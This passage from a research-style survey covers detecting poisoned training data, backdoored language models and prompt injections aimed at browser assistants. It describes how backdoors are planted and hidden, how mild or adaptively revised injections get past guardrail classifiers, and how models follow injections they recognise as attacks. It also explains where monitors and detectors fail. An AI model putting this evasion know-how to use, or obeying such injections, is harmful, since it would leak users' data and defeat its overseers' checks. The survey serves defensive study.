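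Unlike the poisoned documents, which contained the gibberish itself, the web pages contain a request for random numbers but usually not the numbers. A model trained on these pages would therefore mainly learn that such requests appear on web pages.

Injected pages could do more harm while a developer is recording training traces, as in Boisvert and colleagues' environment-poisoning experiment. Most injections on the web would be poorly suited to this, because they would make the teacher model suddenly produce nonsense, which would probably fail the quality checks. An injection that presented a data leak as a normal part of the task would be more likely to pass, as the one in that experiment did.

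### What field observation misses

Surveys mainly detect the kinds of attack they search for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of injections tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched for phrases that do this. Their method could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and would probably have missed Zenity's Hebrew treasure hunt and the fake security check that Trail of Bits used against Comet. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* has the same limitation, since it started from a short list of well-known phrases. The surveys may therefore understate attackers' skill.

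Searching for phrases also produces many false positives. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false positives, many from people discussing or testing prompt injection. A language model was no more reliable, as people confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items it had labelled as attacks. A count that nobody has checked by hand could therefore be far too high, even though the search also misses attacks with unusual wording.

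Common Crawl also contains no private emails or calendar invitations, and little from social media or pages that require a login. Several of the demonstrated attacks began in these sources. A hostile website can also show its injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl's crawler.

A survey of pages can't show what an assistant did after reading them. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by identifying 58,036 apparent injections on pages that a working browser agent had read, but the agent didn't necessarily obey them. A successful leak may look like an ordinary page visit or forum reply in the logs. The user may see only the summary they asked for, and so have nothing to report.

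Backdoors are even harder to observe. A dormant backdoor generates no traffic, and the page that triggers it may contain only an ordinary phrase, with nothing for a scanner to flag. An investigator who noticed the leak might check the page for an injection, find nothing, and attribute the leak to a model error.

For these reasons, an absence of recorded victims is weak evidence that there were none. If each incident has an independent chance $q$ of being discovered and published, the chance that $N$ incidents leave no record is

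$$P(\text{no record}) = (1-q)^N.$$

If each incident had a 1% chance of leaving a record, 100 incidents would leave none about 37% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is probably lower for backdoors than for injections, because injections leave text on a page.

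## Detecting poisoned training data and poisoned models

An attacker who trains a model can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. In the paper's example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it flip any decision by slightly altering the application.

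Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier that answers $+1$ or $-1$, and $\tilde h$ the version with the backdoor. The key turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ for which

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the bank may examine.

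In the first, the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers, and the attack works on any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and a valid signature flips the answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who inspected the weights might still notice the signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

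In the second version, the bank can see the weights and the training data and still can't detect the backdoor. This proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, such as

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where training sets the $w_i$ but the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. It picks them so that adding a secret vector to $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and so flips the decision. To tell these numbers from honest ones, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers consider infeasible.

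Neither proof covers a language model that picks one of many possible actions on a web page. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train language models. The signature idea is easier to apply to these models. Kaneko (2026) reports in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The attacker must control the weights or the randomness of training, so these attacks are a risk for a developer who downloads a base model from a stranger. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable.

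### What poisoned data can hide

Kaneko proved a related limit on attackers who can only poison data. Let $V(x)=1$ if an input $x$ contains the trigger and $0$ if it doesn't. The attacker conveys this rule to the model through a set $S$ of examples, some with the trigger and the malicious response, others with neither. If the finished model responds correctly to new inputs, training has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and get a detector,

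$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x),$$

where $B$ is 1 if the trained model gives the malicious response to $x$. The detector makes no more errors than the backdoor itself. It also follows that an attacker can't use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. In the first test, the trigger was a large number in a single secret position. The attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the second test, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither side's models did better than chance.

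However, a developer who suspects nothing has no labelled examples of the trigger, so the proof offers little help. It concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, which Kaneko separates from detecting that a backdoor exists. If Ines's leak were discovered, the developer of her assistant could collect product listings that trigger it and train a detector to find others.

Kaneko also tried to get the examples from the poisoned model itself, using an older tool that searches for inputs likely to produce a given bad output. The search required knowing that output in advance. It worked for triggers that combined up to eight strings, although more complex triggers needed more examples. Most runs failed with ten strings.

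### What each method requires

A developer can look for poison in the training data, in the finished model's weights, or in the behaviour of the running agent. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Model's weights | Clean reference | Knowledge of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen training data with a guardrail model | No | No | A general description of harmful content |
| Monitor what fine-tuning changed in the weights | Yes | The original model and normal inputs | None |
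| Recover the trigger from text the model memorised | Yes | No | A test for the bad behaviour |
| Probe the model's internal activity | Yes | Normal inputs, to set a threshold | Triggered examples, or a guess at how the backdoor looks inside the model |
| Classify the agent's behaviour | No | Normal sessions | Examples of malicious sessions |

A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't see the model's weights, so it can use only the first and last methods. If it also didn't train the model, it has no training data to screen.

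### Screening the traces

Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models on their poisoned training data. The table shows the results for the web agents. The directly poisoned samples contained only a harmless-looking passage, while the environment-poisoned ones contained the instruction that had misled the teacher model.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning: true positives | Direct poisoning: false positives | Environment poisoning: true positives | Environment poisoning: false positives |
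|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the largest share of directly poisoned samples, but it flagged an even larger share of harmless ones. A sample it flagged was therefore slightly less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random.

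AprielGuard did better than chance, but most of its alarms would still be false. Suppose a developer uses it to screen 45,000 clean samples and 454 poisoned ones, enough to make the agent leak data almost every time. It would flag about 14 poisoned samples and 279 clean ones, so the share of correct alarms would be

$$\frac{0.0319 \times 454}{0.0319 \times 454 + 0.0062 \times 45{,}000} \approx \frac{14}{293} \approx 5\%.$$

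If the developer deleted everything flagged, the 279 false alarms would do little damage because they are a tiny part of the dataset. The more serious problem is that about 440 poisoned samples would remain. A person who checked all 293 alarms might do much better, since the poisoned samples shared the same hidden passage and finding one could lead to the rest. Boisvert and colleagues did not test such a review, and an attacker could make it harder by varying the passage's wording.

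Samples created by environment poisoning contain an actual instruction that guardrail models can detect, and AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned samples with no false alarms. The researchers report that 372 would have remained, although the detection rate implies about 381. Both numbers exceed the 225 samples that were enough to have some effect in the direct-poisoning experiment.

That comparison doesn't show that the attack would have remained fully effective after filtering, because 225 was a bare minimum from an experiment with a different trigger. Boisvert and colleagues don't report training a student model on the filtered data, which would have settled the question.

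Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian caught none of the environment-poisoned web samples. The researchers suggest that the injected instruction hijacked the guardrail models too. This is possible, but the two models had caught less than 1% of the directly poisoned samples, so their detection rate had little room to fall.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 51.8% of harmless samples in the direct-poisoning test on τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Customer-service tasks involve addresses and payment details, and the model treated these as suspicious wherever they appeared. In the environment-poisoned version, it caught 20.8% of the poisoned samples. At that rate, 158 of 200 poisoned samples would remain, and 100 had been enough for a 97% leak rate. The filter would also remove about half of the clean data.

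Guardrail models have difficulty detecting these attacks because a single step often looks legitimate. Sending a customer's address to an outside server is normal if the server belongs to the courier. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that detection has to take into account the whole interaction and the user's goal. Attackers can also make the trigger harder to notice. Zhang and Pei describe earlier work in which language-model agents wrote trigger phrases that fit their context and evaded detectors based on GPT models.

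### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

A developer who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a detector that works this way and needs neither the fine-tuning data nor any example of the trigger.

For selected weight matrices in each layer, the detector computes the change and splits it into directions ordered by size:

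$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{tuned}} - W_{\mathrm{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. The method assumes that the largest changes correspond to the main behaviours the model learned, including any backdoor. It keeps the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer.

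While the model runs, the detector compares these directions with the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text. It records the highest and lowest similarity to each direction on normal inputs, then flags any later input that falls outside that range for any direction. A trigger should activate a direction that ordinary text barely activates.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested a detector on nine set-ups in which a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged at least 93% of triggered responses in eight set-ups, with false positive rates below 1%, but only 67% in the ninth. They attribute the lower rate to the detector having learned to accept trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the supposedly normal inputs.

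When Boisvert and colleagues used the same detector on their backdoored agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Its 100% true positive rate is therefore not useful to a developer, because it flagged almost every task.

The researchers blame the inputs they used to define normal behaviour. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 samples, mostly of general tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces that other researchers had also collected in WebArena, but even traces from the same websites were apparently too different.

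Zhong and Raghunathan's own analysis supports this explanation. If all inputs come from the same source, the newest of $n$ inputs has a chance of at most about $2/n$ of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With $t$ directions,

$$\text{false positive rate} \lesssim \frac{2t}{n}.$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions under the default settings. After 10,000 normal inputs, the false positive rate should be at most about 26%, so a rate of 100% indicates that the harmless tasks came from a different source. With 1,000 inputs, the formula guarantees no limit on the false positive rate, and guaranteeing a limit of 1% would take 256,000 inputs.

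Detection may be especially difficult for browsing agents. Fine-tuning a general model to browse changes much of its behaviour, so many of the largest directions could reflect ordinary browsing skills. Browser assistants also process new kinds of pages all the time. A developer could collect normal inputs from its users, but if a trigger appeared among them, the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

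The original weights may also be unavailable, for instance if an attacker publishes a model without releasing the version it came from. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to a fine-tuned model's weights alone. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took advantage of the fact that models memorise parts of their training data. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that models with backdoors often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps:

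1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then collects 510 outputs under different settings for randomness. Some of these outputs repeat training examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary questions and ranks them by how much they disturb the model.
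4. It tests the ten highest-ranked candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

The ranking in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, in the technical sense that the model gives it little weight when processing the other words. The model becomes more certain of its next words. And the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely. For a candidate $x$, the scanner computes

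$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $P$ is a set of ordinary questions, the three terms measure the three signs, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their importance. A low score suggests a trigger.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would raise no alarm on any of 13 about 5% of the time.

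The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to incomplete or altered versions of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative words set off the backdoors it tested. An attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on such a model.

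The scanner requires no clean copy of the model and no guess at the trigger, but its last step requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for repeated text and another for insecure code. They did not test browsing agents. To scan a browser assistant, a developer would need a test for leaks or unwanted clicks, probably with simulated pages and accounts.

The method is also designed for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its first step on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The experiment used one randomness setting, not the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers defined by meaning are much harder to recover from memorised text. The combinations of everyday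 words that Zhang and Pei used could be similarly hard to recover.

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the bad behaviour it causes is already known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested this with triggers defined by meaning, such as the prompt stating a certain year. They found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates how hard it is to find a backdoor that someone else has planted. The firm offered three language models with 671 billion parameters each and a warm-up model with 7 billion. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

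In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant, zxsimon, describes trying an adapted version of Microsoft's method on the warm-up model and finding nothing useful. Comparing the model's weights with those of the original model worked better. When zxsimon and a friend amplified the difference between the two sets of weights, the model began reciting the golden ratio, which was the planted behaviour. Another contestant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, also reports partial success from examining the weights, after prompting the model and examining its activations had failed.

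On the large models, zxsimon's team found strings that reliably caused strange, endless repetition. Their string for the first model did not resemble the official trigger, which was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation. An automated search can therefore find an input that makes a model misbehave without finding the planted backdoor. A developer who then trained the model to ignore that input might wrongly conclude that the model had no backdoor.

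### Probing internal activations

A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, can detect a trigger very well if the developer already has examples with and without it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch language after a fixed trigger, then used the models' internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

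In 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed a probe built from pairs of sentences with opposite meanings, such as honest and deceptive ones, so it does not need triggered examples. The difference between the model's activations on the two sentences gives a direction, and the probe measures how far later activations point that way. This direction may capture an internal sign that the model is about to misbehave, if the model has one.

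Zhong and Raghunathan tried probes of this kind on a model that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate requests with the trigger from those without it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers a possible reason. In the models it examined, the trigger made a harmful request look harmless internally, so a probe for harmfulness would have less to detect.

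Methods that look for clusters in unlabeled activations need triggered inputs to be fairly common. In Zhong and Raghunathan's test, such a method separated the triggered prompts when the data contained 313 of them but failed when it contained ten. A browser assistant might encounter a trigger once in many thousands of pages.

The probes also gave zxsimon false leads. Harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers, perhaps because the probes responded to any unfamiliar text. Web pages contain a lot of unusual text, such as product codes and broken formatting, so the probes could raise many false alarms in a browser.

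Bullwinkel and colleagues object that auditing a model with a probe requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which auditors rarely have. This matters less if the probe runs while the assistant is working, because the attacker then supplies the trigger. The probe would have to detect the attack before the assistant sent the data. It would also need a recognisable signal inside the model, and a model that learned to leak data as a routine part of shopping might not produce one.

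### Watching the running agent

A backdoor that passes every earlier check can still be looked for while the agent runs. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, that inspected the agent's observations and actions as it worked. On τ-Bench, the agent with an environment-poisoned backdoor leaked data in every task with either guardrail on. On WebArena, the leak rate was 91.65% without a guardrail, 92.73% with Granite Guardian and 84.55% with LlamaFirewall.

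Another approach looks for unusual patterns in what the agent does and ignores the text. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 sessions from agents running on six language models. Half of the sessions were malicious. The detector used 51 measurements, including the time between steps, the order of tool calls, the number of files read and the amount of data returned.

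| Training data for the detector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sessions from the same model | 92.7% |
| Sessions from one other model | 49.2% |
| Sessions from all six models | 89.8% |
| Sessions from all six models, labelled by model | 90.6% |

A detector trained on one model did no better on another than guessing, which would be right half the time. Timing varied greatly between models, and Sanna notes that this may partly come from the providers' hardware. Training the detector on all six models solved most of the problem, and including the model's identity as an input added less than one percentage point. A developer who changes the model behind an assistant would probably need to collect new sessions and retrain the detector.

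The detector would still raise many false alarms. Sanna considers a company with 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them malicious. The detector would catch about 93 of those and wrongly flag about 703 harmless sessions, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

The detector's accuracy may not carry over to trained backdoors, because Sanna did not train any. In some malicious sessions, the agent's instructions contained examples of data theft, and in others Sanna had altered the agent's tools to copy data. Sanna also kept only malicious sessions that differed measurably from normal ones, which made detection easier.

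These simulated attacks were much easier to notice than the leak in Ines's shop. Agents read an average of 12.3 files in sessions with simulated theft, compared with 2.1 in normal sessions. Ines's assistant made a single extra request, which would barely change the number of steps, their order or the time they took.

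## Detecting malicious instructions in web pages

A prompt injection has to put an instruction where the assistant will read it, so a detector can look for instructions, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary phrase. But harmless pages also contain many instructions, and whether one of them is an attack depends on what the user asked for.

### Instructions on harmless pages

A detector cannot judge some instructions on a web page without also reading the user's request. For example, a shop's page may tell visitors to enter a delivery address and press "Continue". The assistant should comply if the user asked it to buy a tent, but if she asked only for a price comparison, complying would give away her address for no reason.

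In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort outside text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. They argue that most detectors merge the first two classes and so raise false alarms. Their detector measures attention, the weight that the model gives to the user's request as it processes each word of the outside text. This weight tends to be lower when the text contains conflicting instructions. A version trained on all three classes caught more attacks than one trained only to separate attacks from everything else. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it mainly on examples written by GPT-4o.

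Detectors that cannot see the user's request often judge text by its wording. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested such detectors on legal contracts, which consist largely of directives, using 504 sentences that varied wording and purpose separately. Five detectors scored harmless directives higher than attacks written in the same style. Only one detector, Wolf Defender, scored the attacks noticeably higher, and it still missed too many attacks or raised too many false alarms for practical use.

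Detectors can also miss an attack because it sounds innocent. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three detectors gave average attack probabilities of 7%, 0.5% and 0.3% to documents containing a planted instruction in mild language. The hostile review in Ines's shop is similarly mild, presenting sending her details as a routine part of the purchase.

### What researchers have proved

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. David C therefore warns that comparing the two is dangerous, because it suggests that prompt injection can also be completely fixed. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to distrust any product that claims to stop them. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

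Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. Suppose someone examines a model's internal representation $Z$ of a piece of text and tries to tell whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{Z\mid \mathrm{trusted}},\, P_{Z\mid \mathrm{untrusted}})\big).$$

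The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible observer would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions to act will depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how the attacker encoded it.

The theorem applies when a model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same internal space, nothing unforgeable separates the two, and the decision to act comes from that shared processing. A word such as "send" has the same initial representation whatever its source. For later layers, where the model has taken context into account, the proof assumes that the distributions of representations from trusted and untrusted text overlap. The result rules out a guarantee but does not show how often attacks succeed. It also does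 not cover models with separate encoders for the two kinds of text, or assistants in which outside software decides which actions to allow. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the representation of data so that, from the first layer onward, a model can distinguish it from instructions. This improved separation but did not guarantee it.

A page detector treats the whole page as untrusted and has to predict whether it will mislead the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that a filter can fail at this if it runs much faster than the model. In the proof, an attacker hides an instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that anyone can open after a set amount of computation. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter can't detect that the text contains a puzzle.

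The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide them in, and that someone has built the model to solve them. The last assumption makes the attack a remote concern for today's assistants, although detectors do usually use much less compute than the models they protect. A second theorem, which doesn't require a difference in speed, shows that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no practical filter can detect the attacker's messages. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, because it reacts to text that looks harmless to anyone without the key.

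### Where a page classifier sits

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe a detector that Perplexity developed with Purdue University. It checks content after the browser has fetched it and before the assistant's model reads it:

1. Developers mark every tool that can return untrusted content, such as those that open web pages or read emails.
2. When a marked tool returns something, the software discards any summary that a model has added and keeps the raw content. Otherwise an attacker could write a page whose summary leaves out the attack.
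3. The software cuts long pages into chunks, and a classifier scores all the chunks at once while the assistant plans its next step.
4. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the software replaces the whole page with a notice. The notice doesn't repeat the suspicious text, which might otherwise influence the assistant after all.

If a page is blocked whenever any one of its chunks is flagged, long pages are more likely to cause false alarms. If each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page with ten chunks has a 9.6% chance. Chunking can also hide an attack whose parts look harmless separately, for example when half is in the header and half is in the footer.

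Anthropic pairs Claude in Chrome with classifiers that scan for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When the classifiers identify an attack, they adjust Claude's behaviour.

### BrowseSafe

Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 pages, some with attacks and some without, to train and test their classifier. They gave both kinds harmless features that resemble hiding places for attacks, such as comments in the page's code and hidden form fields. Without these features, the classifier memorised words common in attacks.

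The finished BrowseSafe classifier caught 84.1% of attacks, and its published scores imply a false positive rate of about 1.7%. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported a detection rate of 91%, but that figure matches a combined score that also rewards letting harmless pages through. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector, caught at most 22% of attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 80% to 86% but typically took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one second.

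Across the more than 20 models tested, detectors were best at finding attacks in places that people never see. Average accuracy, with attacked and harmless pages weighted equally, was about 92% for attacks in hidden form fields and about 75% for attacks in visible paragraphs. Among attack types, those in languages other than English were the hardest to detect, at 76%.

The classifier also worked better on new websites than on new hiding places for malicious instructions. Its performance did not drop on websites withheld from its training, but withholding some hiding places lowered its F1 score from 0.905 to 0.788. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

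### BrowseSafe++ and its matched pages

The attacks in BrowseSafe were synthetic. For *BrowseSafe++*, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a keyword search picked out about 1.09 million distinct candidate pages. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and only the 5.3% of pages with at least four of six votes for an injection advanced to the next stage.

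The researchers kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to remove private information. They then paired the page with a copy that was identical except for the missing injection. This produced 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain injections from production and the rest come from BrowseSafe. Every page exists in four views: HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The pairs cover 80 languages, but 89% of the injections are at least partly in English. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shares no language with its page.

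Matched pages solve a problem with ordinary test sets. If the attacked pages come mostly from spammy forums and the clean ones from newspapers, a detector can score well by recognising forums. Let $x^+$ be an attacked page and $x^-$ its clean copy. A detector that reacts only to topic, layout or style gives both the same answer, so over many pairs

$$\text{true positive rate} = \text{false positive rate}.$$

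Any gap between the two rates must therefore come from the injection. Chen and colleagues also used the pairs to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{BCE}(f(x^+),1) + \mathrm{BCE}(f(x^-),0)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Softplus}\big(m - f(x^+) + f(x^-)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the detector's score. The first term, binary cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers on each page separately. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the detector unless it scores the attacked page higher than its clean copy by a margin of about $m$.

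The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard with two general-purpose models given written instructions for spotting attacks. Each cell shows the true positive rate, calculated from the published scores, followed by the false positive rate.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
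| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |

On screenshots, a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard caught 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four general models tested on screenshots, wrongly flagged 28% of clean pages.

Half the pages in this test contain attacks, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight pages per million. At that frequency, a detector with BrowseSafe-Guard's error rates on HTML would raise about 13,500 false alarms for every eight attacks it caught. An assistant's users may visit a riskier mix of pages, but most warnings would probably still be false.

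The true positive rates may also be too high. An injection entered the benchmark only if a classifier or keyword search found it and most of the models' votes confirmed it, so attacks that current detectors miss are largely absent. The pairs also can't show whether a detector can distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones. The clean copy lacks the injection, so a detector that flagged any text addressed to an AI could do well. Testing this would require a third copy with a harmless instruction in the same place.

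Different views of a page expose different attacks. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. False alarms from all three views would then count too.

### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes whether an injection is present from whether the attack succeeds, since a model may read an instruction and ignore it. BrowseSafe++ shows that models can also follow injections they recognize when asked. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models an ordinary task on each attacked page and separately asked the same models whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had correctly flagged that page in the other test.

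The count of followed injections was on the high side because it included partial compliance and the models were instructed to finish the task without asking for confirmation. Even so, a model's ability to detect injections does not reliably indicate how safe it is as an assistant. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

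All these detection rates were measured against fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are revised to beat a specific defence. Its automated search improved attacks over several rounds, much as the one in SOPBench did. Original evaluations of most of the defences found attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

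Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors. The search evaded Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. It received each detector's verdict and confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. But people in a public competition with more than 500 participants also got past every detector. Many successful attacks read like routine office policy, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of harmless text.

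Another defence, MELON, compares two runs of the assistant. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If the assistant attempts the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to the content. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with it. It achieved the higher rate by writing instructions that did not apply during a summary.

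*BrowseSafe++* brought this kind of test to web pages a year later. Chen and colleagues made up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, revising the injection after every failure. The original injections had succeeded on at most 4% of tasks against any of the seven models. After revision, the rates were 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five.

The researchers then repeated the attack on one of those models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first.

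| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts (64 if none succeeded) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| User's task completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked about 95% of the original injections, but the attacker eventually succeeded on most tasks. Nearly all the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had let through.

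### Whether a leaky detector is worth having

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Based on the table, an attacker who posts one fixed injection across many sites would succeed about a third as often with a detector in place. This is a real benefit because most injections found on the live web are crude and fixed.

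How much detection helps against a determined attacker depends on where the attacker tests the attack. Seven extra attempts take almost no effort on a private copy of the browser, and Zenity refined its calendar invitation this way. Testing on a company's live system is riskier because failures leave records, and David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) objects that even a tiny failure rate is unacceptable when an assistant can reach email or a bank account. This is a good reason not to rely on a detector alone, but it doesn't justify removing one that works. The stronger argument for removal is that BrowseSafe-Guard made the assistant fail about one more harmless task in every 15. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) responds to the weakness of detectors by enforcing rules outside the model.

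### Telling an injection from a backdoor after a leak

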